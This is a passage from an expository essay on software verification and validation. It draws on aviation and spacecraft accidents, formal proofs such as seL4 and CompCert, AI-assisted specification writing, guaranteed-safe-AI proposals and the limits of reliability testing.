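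The Ariane 5 error resembles that of the infusion pump whose specification left out the drug's strength. But nobody had written down what the ward needed, whereas the Ariane team knew the planned trajectory and used it in other simulations. The team could have found the gap in the specification by comparing two sets of documents, without consulting any user. Pezzè and Young would call that comparison verification because both sides of it are descriptions. The supplier, however, had to start from the document that contained the mistake, so it could not have found the mistake by testing against that document.

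The board identified two tests that could have revealed the error. The supplier could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight. The project could also have included the real units in its simulations of the whole flight. It had planned to do so, but in 1992 chose to use a software model instead, partly because it considered the units fully qualified already. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. This is unusually strong support for the board's claim, since few investigators can rerun an accident with the proposed check in place.

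### Warsaw and the meaning of "on the ground"

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an earth bank. One pilot and one passenger died. For about nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway, neither the spoilers nor the thrust reversers worked. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wing to reduce its lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards.

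Both devices are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's computers allowed them to operate only when sensors indicated a landing. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

- Spoilers: shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, with a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, *or* wheel speed above 72 knots on both.
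- Reversers: shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears.

Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, but the wings were still carrying so much of the weight that the left shock absorber did not compress until the aircraft had travelled another 755 metres. On a flooded runway, tyres can also slide over a film of water without turning fast enough to meet a wheel-speed condition.

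The logic worked as specified, so a test against the specification would have passed. The pilots needed spoilers that would open once the aircraft had landed, even if it came down fast, on one side and in heavy rain. To find the gap, someone would have had to ask which real landings would fail to meet the sensor conditions. Banking into a crosswind and adding speed for windshear are ordinary techniques, and Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 extra knots.

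Relaxing the conditions would not necessarily have been the right fix, because spoilers that open in flight could also kill people. Validating the conditions meant weighing the risk of a rare late deployment against the risk of a rare early one. The crew had no way to override the logic when it was wrong.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, argued that nobody can judge how much a computer contributed to an accident without numbers. The commission's figures allow a rough estimate. The aircraft slowed from 154 knots when the left gear compressed to 72 knots at the end of the 2,800-metre runway, an average deceleration *a* of about 1.9 metres per second squared. From a speed *v*, the distance needed to stop is

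*d* = *v*² / (2*a*).

At first contact the aircraft was moving at 170 knots, or about 87 metres per second, with 2,030 metres of runway left. Without the delay, slowing at the same average rate from that moment, it would have needed about 1,990 metres, so it might have stopped about 40 metres before the end. The same calculation gives almost the same margin if the delay remains but the aircraft is 20 knots slower when the left gear compresses. The estimate is crude, because grip changes with speed and with the depth of the water, but it suggests that removing either the spoiler delay or the extra speed could have prevented the overrun, so neither should be treated as the only cause.

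### The 737 MAX and what pilots would do

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, the company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

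Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only if the aircraft was also under a high gravitational load, and it moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the load condition. After these changes, one false reading was enough to trigger a large movement.

Whether a single sensor was acceptable depended on how dangerous a false activation would be. US certification rules do not allow any single fault to cause a "catastrophic" failure, but Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds.

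Boeing did test this assumption with pilots in a simulator. In a 2019 report on assumptions in safety assessments, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that these tests simulated the movement of the tail but not the sensor fault that would cause it. A false reading also sets off a loud vibration of the control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, which the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to deal with at the same time as MCAS. Boeing had therefore done a kind of validation, but not under the conditions that a faulty sensor would create.

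Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 report on the Lion Air accident that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and that the single-sensor design met all the certification requirements. The regulator's standard therefore had the same gap as Boeing's design. The evening before the accident, another Lion Air crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They turned off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. This showed that some crews could respond as Boeing expected, but the design depended on nearly every crew doing so.

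Boeing had early evidence against the assumption. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the US regulator had received details of MCAS in fragments, so its staff had difficulty judging the complete system. The people checking each part against the rules lacked the information to question the assumption behind the whole system.

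The same aircraft also had a plain verification failure. Boeing required every aircraft to show an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the supplier's software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later update. The Lion Air aircraft had no working alert.

### Where investigators disagree

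The four cases can be sorted by comparing the product with its specification and the specification with the need.

| Case | Did the product meet its specification? | Did the specification meet the need? | A check that could have exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | No | Yes | Compare the file's units with the interface specification |
| Ariane 5 | Yes | No | Run the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory |
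| Warsaw | Yes | Not in those conditions | List ordinary landings that fail the "on the ground" conditions |
| 737 MAX: MCAS | Yes | No | Put typical crews in a simulator with a faulty sensor |
| 737 MAX: alert | No | Yes | Test an aircraft without the optional display |

Not everyone would classify the Ariane 5 failure as the table does. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors" in the unit's software. Easterbrook blamed a failure to carry Ariane 5's new requirements through to every part of the design. The French computer scientist Gérard Le Lann argued in a 1997 conference paper that the software was not the real cause. In his view, the engineers had failed to capture the requirements of the whole rocket and its environment, and had given the on-board computing system too little capacity for them. All three accounts fit the same facts, but they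 lead to different remedies: better software reviews, better tracing of requirements, or a different way of engineering the whole system. *The Ariane 5 Failure* links the loss to an older pattern that Henry Petroski described in the history of bridges, where failures often came when engineers extended a successful design after its first careful use.

The Warsaw commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that the aircraft's design had limited what the crew could do, while many outside commentators concentrated on the braking logic. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) analyzed the report using a test from the philosopher David Lewis. Roughly, one event is a cause of another if, in the most similar world where the first did not happen, the second did not happen either. The condition of the runway surface and the earth bank just beyond the runway's end both passed the test, but the commission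 included neither in its conclusions. If there had been open ground instead of a bank, the overrun might have harmed nobody.

Höhl and Ladkin noted, without drawing any further conclusion, that the Polish authorities wrote the report and were also responsible for the bank and the surface. They quoted John Stuart Mill's view that the real cause of an event is all its necessary conditions together, and that nobody has the right to call one of them the cause and the rest mere conditions. Mill's view is persuasive as philosophy, but someone with a limited budget still has to choose which condition to change. Changing the logic would affect every A320, whereas moving the bank would help aircraft at only one airport.

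The official definition of a root cause can determine which error an investigation emphasizes. NASA's rules defined it as the first action or omission in the chain that policy, procedure or an individual could have controlled. Under that definition, the programmer's choice of unit takes precedence over the missing test because it came first. In the news report *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, Tom Gavin, a senior JPL manager, instead called the loss "an end-to-end process problem" and said that a single error of this kind should not have destroyed a mission. The two views are compatible, since people will always make such mistakes and a project therefore needs a check that catches them.

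Investigators can also disagree about the facts. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the false reading on flight 302 to an electrical fault, while the US board thought something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor. The US and French boards also thought the Ethiopian report should have covered the crew's actions more fully. The dispute over the sensor hardly affects what the case shows about validation, because one sensor should not have been able to bring down the aircraft, whatever made it fail.

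### Missing successes

Three of these four accidents involved a specification that did not fit the conditions of use, but that doesn't mean three-quarters of all accidents do. Authors retell these cases because they are clear and dramatic. Investigators study failed projects and have no reason to count the ones that took the same risk without an accident.

The same decisions often did no visible harm. Ariane 4 flew repeatedly with the unprotected conversion. The Airbus that crashed at Warsaw had already made more than 6,700 flights. NASA's board listed an overstretched navigation staff among the contributing causes of the orbiter's loss, but the same office was running Mars Global Surveyor, which was successfully orbiting Mars. Estimating how much a missing check raises the risk would require the failure rates of comparable projects with and without that check.

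Hindsight can also make an error look easier to catch than it was. Once investigators know that a variable overflowed, the three unprotected conversions stand out from everything else the engineers had to consider. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that reviewers on such a programme successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", and that this kind of error is hard to spot.

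NASA's orbiter board also looked for problems with Mars Polar Lander, which was still on its way to Mars when the board published its report on 10 November 1999. The report made eight observations about the lander, on matters such as cold thrusters, unclear responsibilities and an untested navigation file. The lander was lost on 3 December. A later review concluded that its software had most probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The board had just explained one failure in detail and was looking hard for the next, but it missed this probable fatal defect. It had asked the team to recheck the landing software in general, but none of its observations mentioned the touchdown sensors.

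### Errors that engineers found before launch

One way to reduce both problems is to study mistakes that engineers caught in testing, before anyone knew which would have mattered. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) did this for two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Among the errors found during integration and system testing, she identified 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo with potentially significant or catastrophic effects.

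Lutz separated functional faults, in which the software does the wrong thing, from interface faults, in which it interacts wrongly with the rest of the system. Simple coding slips inside a single module were rare. Failures to recognise or understand a requirement caused most of the safety-related functional faults, 62 per cent on Voyager and 79 per cent on Galileo. Misunderstood hardware specifications accounted for 67 per cent of the interface faults on Voyager and 48 per cent on Galileo. Developers on both projects mostly made mistakes where they depended on other people's knowledge, as the programmers of the orbiter's ground software did later.

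These shares do not directly show how many errors were failures of verification and how many were failures of validation. A developer may fail to recognise a requirement because the specification omits it, or may misread one that is clear. The orbiter's unit error would count as an interface problem even though the document was correct.

The share of each kind of error also depends on the stage of testing. By the time engineers assemble a system, programmers have usually tested each module separately and removed many coding mistakes, so requirements and interface errors make up more of the remainder. Lutz's figures cover errors that survived until late testing on two spacecraft from one laboratory, and a count of every mistake made during the projects would probably give different shares.

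In the blog post *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a reviewer of the paper observed that the development process could be called effective because it caught these errors before deployment. That is fair for the 209 errors, but a list of detected errors can't show how many were missed. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, reported that engineers on spacecraft and similar systems continue to discover requirements after deployment. Some validation therefore remains to be done in operation, even after good testing before launch.

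### The loss from a failure and the cost of a repair

People often cite accidents as evidence that late corrections are expensive. Easterbrook opened his paper with Ariane 5's $500 million payload and cited Boehm's 100:1 ratio for requirements errors in the next paragraph. Both figures are reasons to look for errors early, but the $500 million is the value of what a failure destroyed, while the ratio compares the work of a late repair with that of an early one.

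The cost-to-fix ratio does not measure the harm a defect causes if it is left in place. Suppose a programmer would have needed two hours to correct the unit in the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software, whether before launch or in August 1999, when the orbiter was still on its way. The ratio is then 1, yet leaving the defect in place led to the loss of a spacecraft that the Los Angeles Times valued at $125 million. Conversely, a company may spend 100 times as much to correct an awkward report format after delivery as it would have spent before, although the format never harmed anyone.

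The ratio of the $125 million to the price of two hours' programming would not be a point on Boehm's curve, because it would depend almost entirely on the value of the spacecraft. If the same software had guided a probe worth a tenth as much, the ratio would be a tenth as large, even though correcting the program would take the same work.

Of the four cases, only the 737 MAX required the manufacturer to correct the defect across a large fleet already in service. U.S. regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months while Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and limited how often it could activate. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion. That sum covers compensation to airlines and disrupted production as well as the redesign, so it can't be used as a repair cost either.

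A manager can still use the loss from a failure, as a separate term in the decision. An early check is worth paying for if

(repair costs saved) + (reduction in the probability of failure) × (loss if it fails) > cost of the check.

A $100,000 end-to-end test of the orbiter's ground software would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing the spacecraft by more than 0.08 percentage points, even if it saved nothing on repairs. A project with that much at stake can justify the test whether late corrections cost 100 times as much as early ones or the same amount. But it needs to estimate how likely the failure is and how much the test reduces that likelihood, and neither number can be estimated from four accidents.

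## What a mathematical proof of correctness establishes

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification for every permitted input, under stated assumptions. An end-to-end test of the orbiter's ground software, by contrast, would have covered only the thruster firings that somebody tried. Engineers usually write such proofs with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step, because the proofs are too long and tedious for people to check reliably.

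### Proving that a program sorts

Suppose the infusion pump has to show its active alarms in order of urgency, with 1 the most urgent. A sorting routine takes a list *a* and returns a list *b*. An engineer specifies that for any two positions *i* < *j* in the result,

*b*[*i*] ≤ *b*[*j*].

A program that ignores the alarms and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, even though it shows the nurse a blank screen. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so nothing in it is out of order, and a valid proof of correctness takes one line.

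The engineer can repair the specification by also requiring *b* to be a rearrangement of *a*, meaning that every value occurs in *b* exactly as many times as in *a*. If the engineer required only that the same values appear in both, a program could show one alarm when two have urgency 2.

One program that meets the repaired specification starts with an empty result and takes the alarms one at a time. It inserts each alarm before the first one in the result with a larger number, or at the end if there is none. To prove the program correct, the engineer shows that after every step the result is ordered and is a rearrangement of the alarms taken so far.

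1. At the start, the program has taken no alarms and the result is empty, so both conditions hold.
2. If they hold after *k* alarms, they also hold after *k* + 1. The new alarm has only smaller or equal numbers before it and only larger ones after it, so the result is still ordered. The program has added one alarm and removed none, so the result is still a rearrangement.
3. The program takes one alarm per step, so it stops when it has taken them all. The result is then an ordered rearrangement of the whole list.

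This argument covers lists of any length. With five levels of urgency, a tester would need almost ten million tests to try every list of ten alarms.

The proof doesn't show that the specification is what the ward needs. This program shows the older of two equally urgent alarms first, but the specification allows either order, and nurses may need a particular one. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, describes computer scientist Robert Pollack's distinction between two questions about a proof. The formal question is whether the proof follows the rules of its logic, which a computer can check, and the informal one is whether the theorem means what people think it means. The proof about the empty list passes the formal check, but a person has to know what the list is for to see what is wrong with the theorem.

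### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about a working system concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the computer's memory and stops programs from interfering with one another. In 2009, seL4's developers finished proving that its C code, about 8,700 lines, behaves as the specification requires.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed one that fixes the data structures and algorithms, and the C code. For each neighbouring pair, it shows that whenever the more detailed version can move from one state to another, the more abstract version allows a corresponding move. The C code can therefore do only what the abstract specification allows. The proof also implies that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, as long as the assumptions hold.

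seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions. The hardware must work as its makers describe, and so must about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. A further proof, that programs can't learn one another's secrets, doesn't cover what a program could infer by timing operations. The original proof also assumed a correct compiler, but for some processors an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C.

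The seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write, and its proof took about 20. Of those 20, 9 went into general methods and tools. The other 11 went into seL4 itself, which is roughly one person-year for every 800 lines of C. The developers estimated that they could do a similar proof for a new kernel in 6 person-years.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification. An earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, around half of them to correct mistakes in the design or algorithms. Attempting a proof can therefore expose a mistake in a specification when the mistake contradicts something else the developers need to prove.

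The proof also added a lot of work to some late changes. Adding a simple, independent operation took less than a week of extra proof work. But one change that affected less than 5 per cent of the code took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort, because it broke properties that other parts of the proof relied on. This fits Boehm's explanation that late changes cost more because people have already built other work, in this case proofs, on an early decision.

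According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code through testing or use since 2009. In the same period, they found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own count, but the contrast is good evidence because the verified and unverified code belong to the same system.

However, this count could not include mistakes in the specification, because a functional correctness defect is a difference between the code and the specification. The developers still test verified code, partly as a form of validation, to confirm that the kernel's interface is what they intended.

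### Compilers and random programs

A compiler usually translates a program into machine instructions, and a mistake in the compiler can produce instructions that violate what was proved about the source code. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program does. Researchers used Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, to compare CompCert with ordinary compilers.

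Csmith generates test programs without specifying their correct output. Its developers therefore compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables, and treated any disagreement as a sign of an error, taking the majority output as correct. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that this method could fail if compilers share mistakes, but Csmith's developers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They thought this was because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways.

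"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported 325 errors in 11 compilers over three years. One of them was CompCert, which has a mathematical proof that its translations are correct. Its wrong translations came from parts that the proof did not cover. Six were in the unproved code that first reads a program. Two others produced an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field, because CompCert's model of the processor omitted that limit. The next tool in the chain rejected those instructions, so the mistake did no harm. After repairs, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong translations in CompCert, while every other compiler tested had errors in the stage that optimises programs.

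That is strong evidence that the proof removed a common kind of error, but it doesn't show how large CompCert's advantage is today. In a later run of a million random programs, one of Csmith's developers found no errors in CompCert or in two ordinary compilers, GCC and Clang. Csmith's reports had helped the developers of GCC and Clang remove errors, so the same test no longer showed a difference between those compilers and CompCert.

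People have continued to find mistakes in CompCert's unproved parts. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions an instruction that CompCert printed with its parts in the wrong order, and two instructions whose formal descriptions failed to mention that they overwrite certain registers. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined everything that CompCert's users have to trust, including the proof assistant Coq. People have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, but Monniaux and Boulmé thought it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers had accidentally relied on one that also escaped inspection and testing.

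*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome combines proof with other checks to produce software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, and a program translates it into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks that the C contains the same blocks and connections and runs each block before any that need its output. CompCert then translates the C into machine code. These steps preserve the meaning of the diagram, but Framatome still has to validate the final system because the diagram can describe the wrong response to an emergency.

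### Three verified systems with sixteen bugs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three research systems that had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system stores copies of the same data on several computers and must keep them consistent when a machine crashes or the network is unreliable. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it under simulated faults.

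| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server assumed that it would receive each request in one piece, and failed when it received part of one. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the program that searches for proofs had crashed. |
| Specifications and client checks | 2 | A specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. |

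The crash in the second row happened because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The tool that ran the program read a line reporting no errors and stopped before the line reporting the crash, so it would have passed any program being checked.

Another failure came from code that a tool had generated from a proved program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it catch up crashed, because the function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. The proof had not accounted for the memory limit.

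The request carried out twice is closest to the sorting example. If a network delivers "add 1 to the counter" twice, the counter should rise by only 1. IronFleet's program handled this properly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable duplicate detection, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include this property. They added a comment to make the limit clear. A user still could not rely on the proof for protection against duplicates.

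The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how any of the verified systems carried out its protocol, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. In four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports from one year. They warned against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But protocols are hard to program, so the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems suggests that the proofs were effective for the parts they covered.

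Fonseca and colleagues describe verification as a kind of redundancy, because it will miss a mistake in a proved component only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it. But an engineer who never thinks about duplicate requests is likely to leave them out of both the program and the specification.

### The dispute over proof

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs about programs would never earn the trust that mathematicians have in theorems. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use the result in their own work, and nobody would do this for thousands of lines of tedious logic about a single program.

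Proof assistants have weakened this argument. Few people can have read all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, but they don't need to, because a small program checks every line. The social process now applies to that checker, which many projects use and many people have reason to examine. Forty years after the paper, a 2019 post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, quoted the Csmith developers' praise for CompCert.

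The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). People can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and they can learn what it does only from experience. The proof about the alarm list shows what an ideal machine would display, but the pump's display also depends on its chips and power supply. Fetzer concluded that a proof can't guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory.

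Ten computer scientists, including Victor Basili and Nancy Leveson, replied in an angry letter to the journal that Fetzer had misunderstood the field and was attacking a claim that verification researchers did not make. The logician Jon Barwise saw the problem as common to all applied mathematics, since a theorem about a model applies to the world only as far as the model fits it.

Fetzer was right about the logic, and seL4's developers now say much the same. They write that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to validate them "by other means". A proof is still useful because it removes doubt about the pump's own program, which gets less testing than the processor it runs on. Only the pump's manufacturer and its customers test that program, whereas the processor's makers and millions of users constantly test its basic instructions, which are the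 same for every program.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also argued that requirements start as informal ideas, and that nobody can prove they have been translated correctly into a formal specification. Proof assistants have not weakened this argument.

### Who can check the specification

AI tools make that step more urgent, because they can write programs faster than people can read them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes using the same tools to help turn informal requests into specifications that a computer can check. In its example, a user asks for duplicates to be removed from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that occurred twice. A program can be correct under either reading, and only the user can say which was intended.

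A specification can be useful without being complete. It can be a few tests, a condition that the program checks each time it runs, or a full description for a proof. Lahiri describes two measures of a specification's quality, both based on examples of correct results. A specification is sound for a set of examples if it accepts all of them. Its completeness is the share of wrong results it rejects, where the wrong results are made by deliberately altering the correct ones.

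The sorting specifications show how this works. For the input [3, 1, 2], the correct result is [1, 2, 3], which both versions accept.

| Altered result | Does "ordered" reject it? | Does "an ordered rearrangement" reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 2] | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 2] | No | Yes |
| [1, 2, 2] | No | Yes |
| [] | No | Yes |

Both specifications are sound on this example, but the first has a completeness of 1/4 and the second has a completeness of 1. Fonseca and colleagues recommend a related test, in which engineers deliberately break a working program and check whether it still passes verification.

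Such measures have caught mistakes that experts missed. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, without duplicates, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". The measure of completeness showed that an empty list would always satisfy it. The specification was fixed by also requiring the result to contain every common element.

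A tool can also have the user confirm what a program should do. TiCoder generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs that give different results. It then shows the user one of these inputs with a possible result, and the user says whether the result is right. This takes much less effort than reading a program. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84 per cent of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40 per cent without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

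Each of these methods could fail to find the pump's missing requirement. If every candidate program resumes at the old rate after a change of bag, the tool finds no difference between them that would prompt a question about the drug's strength. The faulty specification would get a perfect score on a set of examples in which all the bags have the same strength. Lahiri's claim that only the user can judge a specification is also harder to apply when users disagree, as the nurse and the pharmacist do about how soon the pump should restart.

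### Proofs and specifications written by AI

Lahiri's survey includes several early results from AI tools that write specifications or proofs. Conditions written by language models caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. VeriStruct, an AI-assisted system, verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data. 3DGen turned the written standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions, from which another tool generated verified programs that read messages in those formats. Most of the surveyed work used self-contained problems, and some used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so it is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

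A proof doesn't become less reliable because an AI system wrote it. Monniaux and Boulmé explain that in Coq, any outside tool may construct a proof by any method, because a small central program checks the finished result. An AI system can therefore make many bad attempts without harm, as long as the checker works.

No proof checker can confirm that a specification matches what people want. A developer who lets an agent write the program, the specification and the proof might receive a correct proof that the program returns an ordered list, and never learn that the list is always empty. AI tools may make proofs easy to produce. If they do, reading and testing specifications will make up a much larger share of the remaining work.

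### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from programs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests can't give enough confidence in highly capable systems, because testers may miss a dangerous behaviour that users or attackers later find. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
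- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a limit on the probability that it fails.

For the pump, the specification could require that the patient always receives the prescribed dose, but the world model would then have to describe the pharmacy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that where people are too complicated to predict, the model should allow a range of behaviour and the verifier should check every possibility. If the model allowed the pharmacy to send bags of any strength, the proof would fail, which would reveal the missing requirement. If the model allowed only one strength, the proof would succeed and the pump would still double the dose.

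An obvious objection is that the world may be too complex for anyone to build an accurate enough model. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the world for *n* steps with a probability of at least

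(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

This formulation shows how demanding the requirement is. If *ε* is one in a thousand, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only about 37 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, *ε* would have to be about one in 100,000. No proof can supply *ε*, because *ε* measures how well the model fits the world. Estimating such a small number takes a great deal of operating experience.

Their second reply is that an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't settle the matter, because to cause harm, a system only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan it might follow. People might also be unable to understand or check the system's model.

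The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three, because engineers can examine and test a written assumption, but they still have to do it. The Airbus at Warsaw also had explicit conditions for what counted as a landing, and nobody had compared them with enough real landings.

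The safety specification raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute can stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it. They reply that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what an AI system should do, and that AI tools could help people write and criticise such statements. A developer can instead write a behaviour specification, which describes in ordinary language how a model should behave. This avoids some of the mathematics, but the model or a judge must then interpret the words.

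The proposal is most plausible for narrow tasks, such as its example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences is far easier to write down than a definition of harm, and engineers can model a machine much better than a society. Biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list and revise it when they discover a new danger.

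## How much operating experience a safety claim needs

Engineers can estimate how likely a system is to fail in use by running it and counting failures, but a very safe system may run for a long time before its first failure.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose the manufacturer of the infusion pump wants to claim that the pump fails less than once in 10,000 hours. If a pump fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour, it gets through one hour with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* hours with probability

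(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

The manufacturer needs a test that a pump with an unacceptable rate would rarely pass. If "rarely" means 5 per cent of the time, then e^(−*pn*) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

For a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, that is 30,000 hours without a failure, which 100 pumps can complete in 12 and a half days. The manufacturer then has 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below that. If one pump fails during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7/*p* hours, and if two fail, it rises to 6.3/*p*.

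The rule holds only if the test hours resemble real use and someone notices every failure, including a doubled dose that the pump's specification allows.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that can bring down an airliner, engineers often want a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The rule then requires 3 billion hours of operation, which would take about 342,000 years with a single system or 342 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

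Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can establish such rates by testing. They used an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear, and Butler and Finelli thought flight computers too expensive to test many more than ten.

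They also examined the shortcuts that other researchers had proposed. One is to repair each defect as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth, and the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the extrapolated line reaches after 23 repairs. But the 23rd defect would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take some 340,000 years.

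Voting among several versions of the program can reduce the failure rate, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input a second, this is a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour, and Knight and Leveson's students had already shown that different programmers make the same mistakes. A team cannot test for independence at this level either, because if the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing has a 92 per cent chance of revealing no joint failure.

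Faster testing helps only when a system receives inputs rarely. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough for Butler and Finelli's target. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would take at least as long as real operation. Someone also has to decide whether each answer is right.

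Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either set reliability targets that tests can verify or give up measuring whether software meets its targets, and wrote that "neither option is very appealing". Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

### What earlier evidence can add

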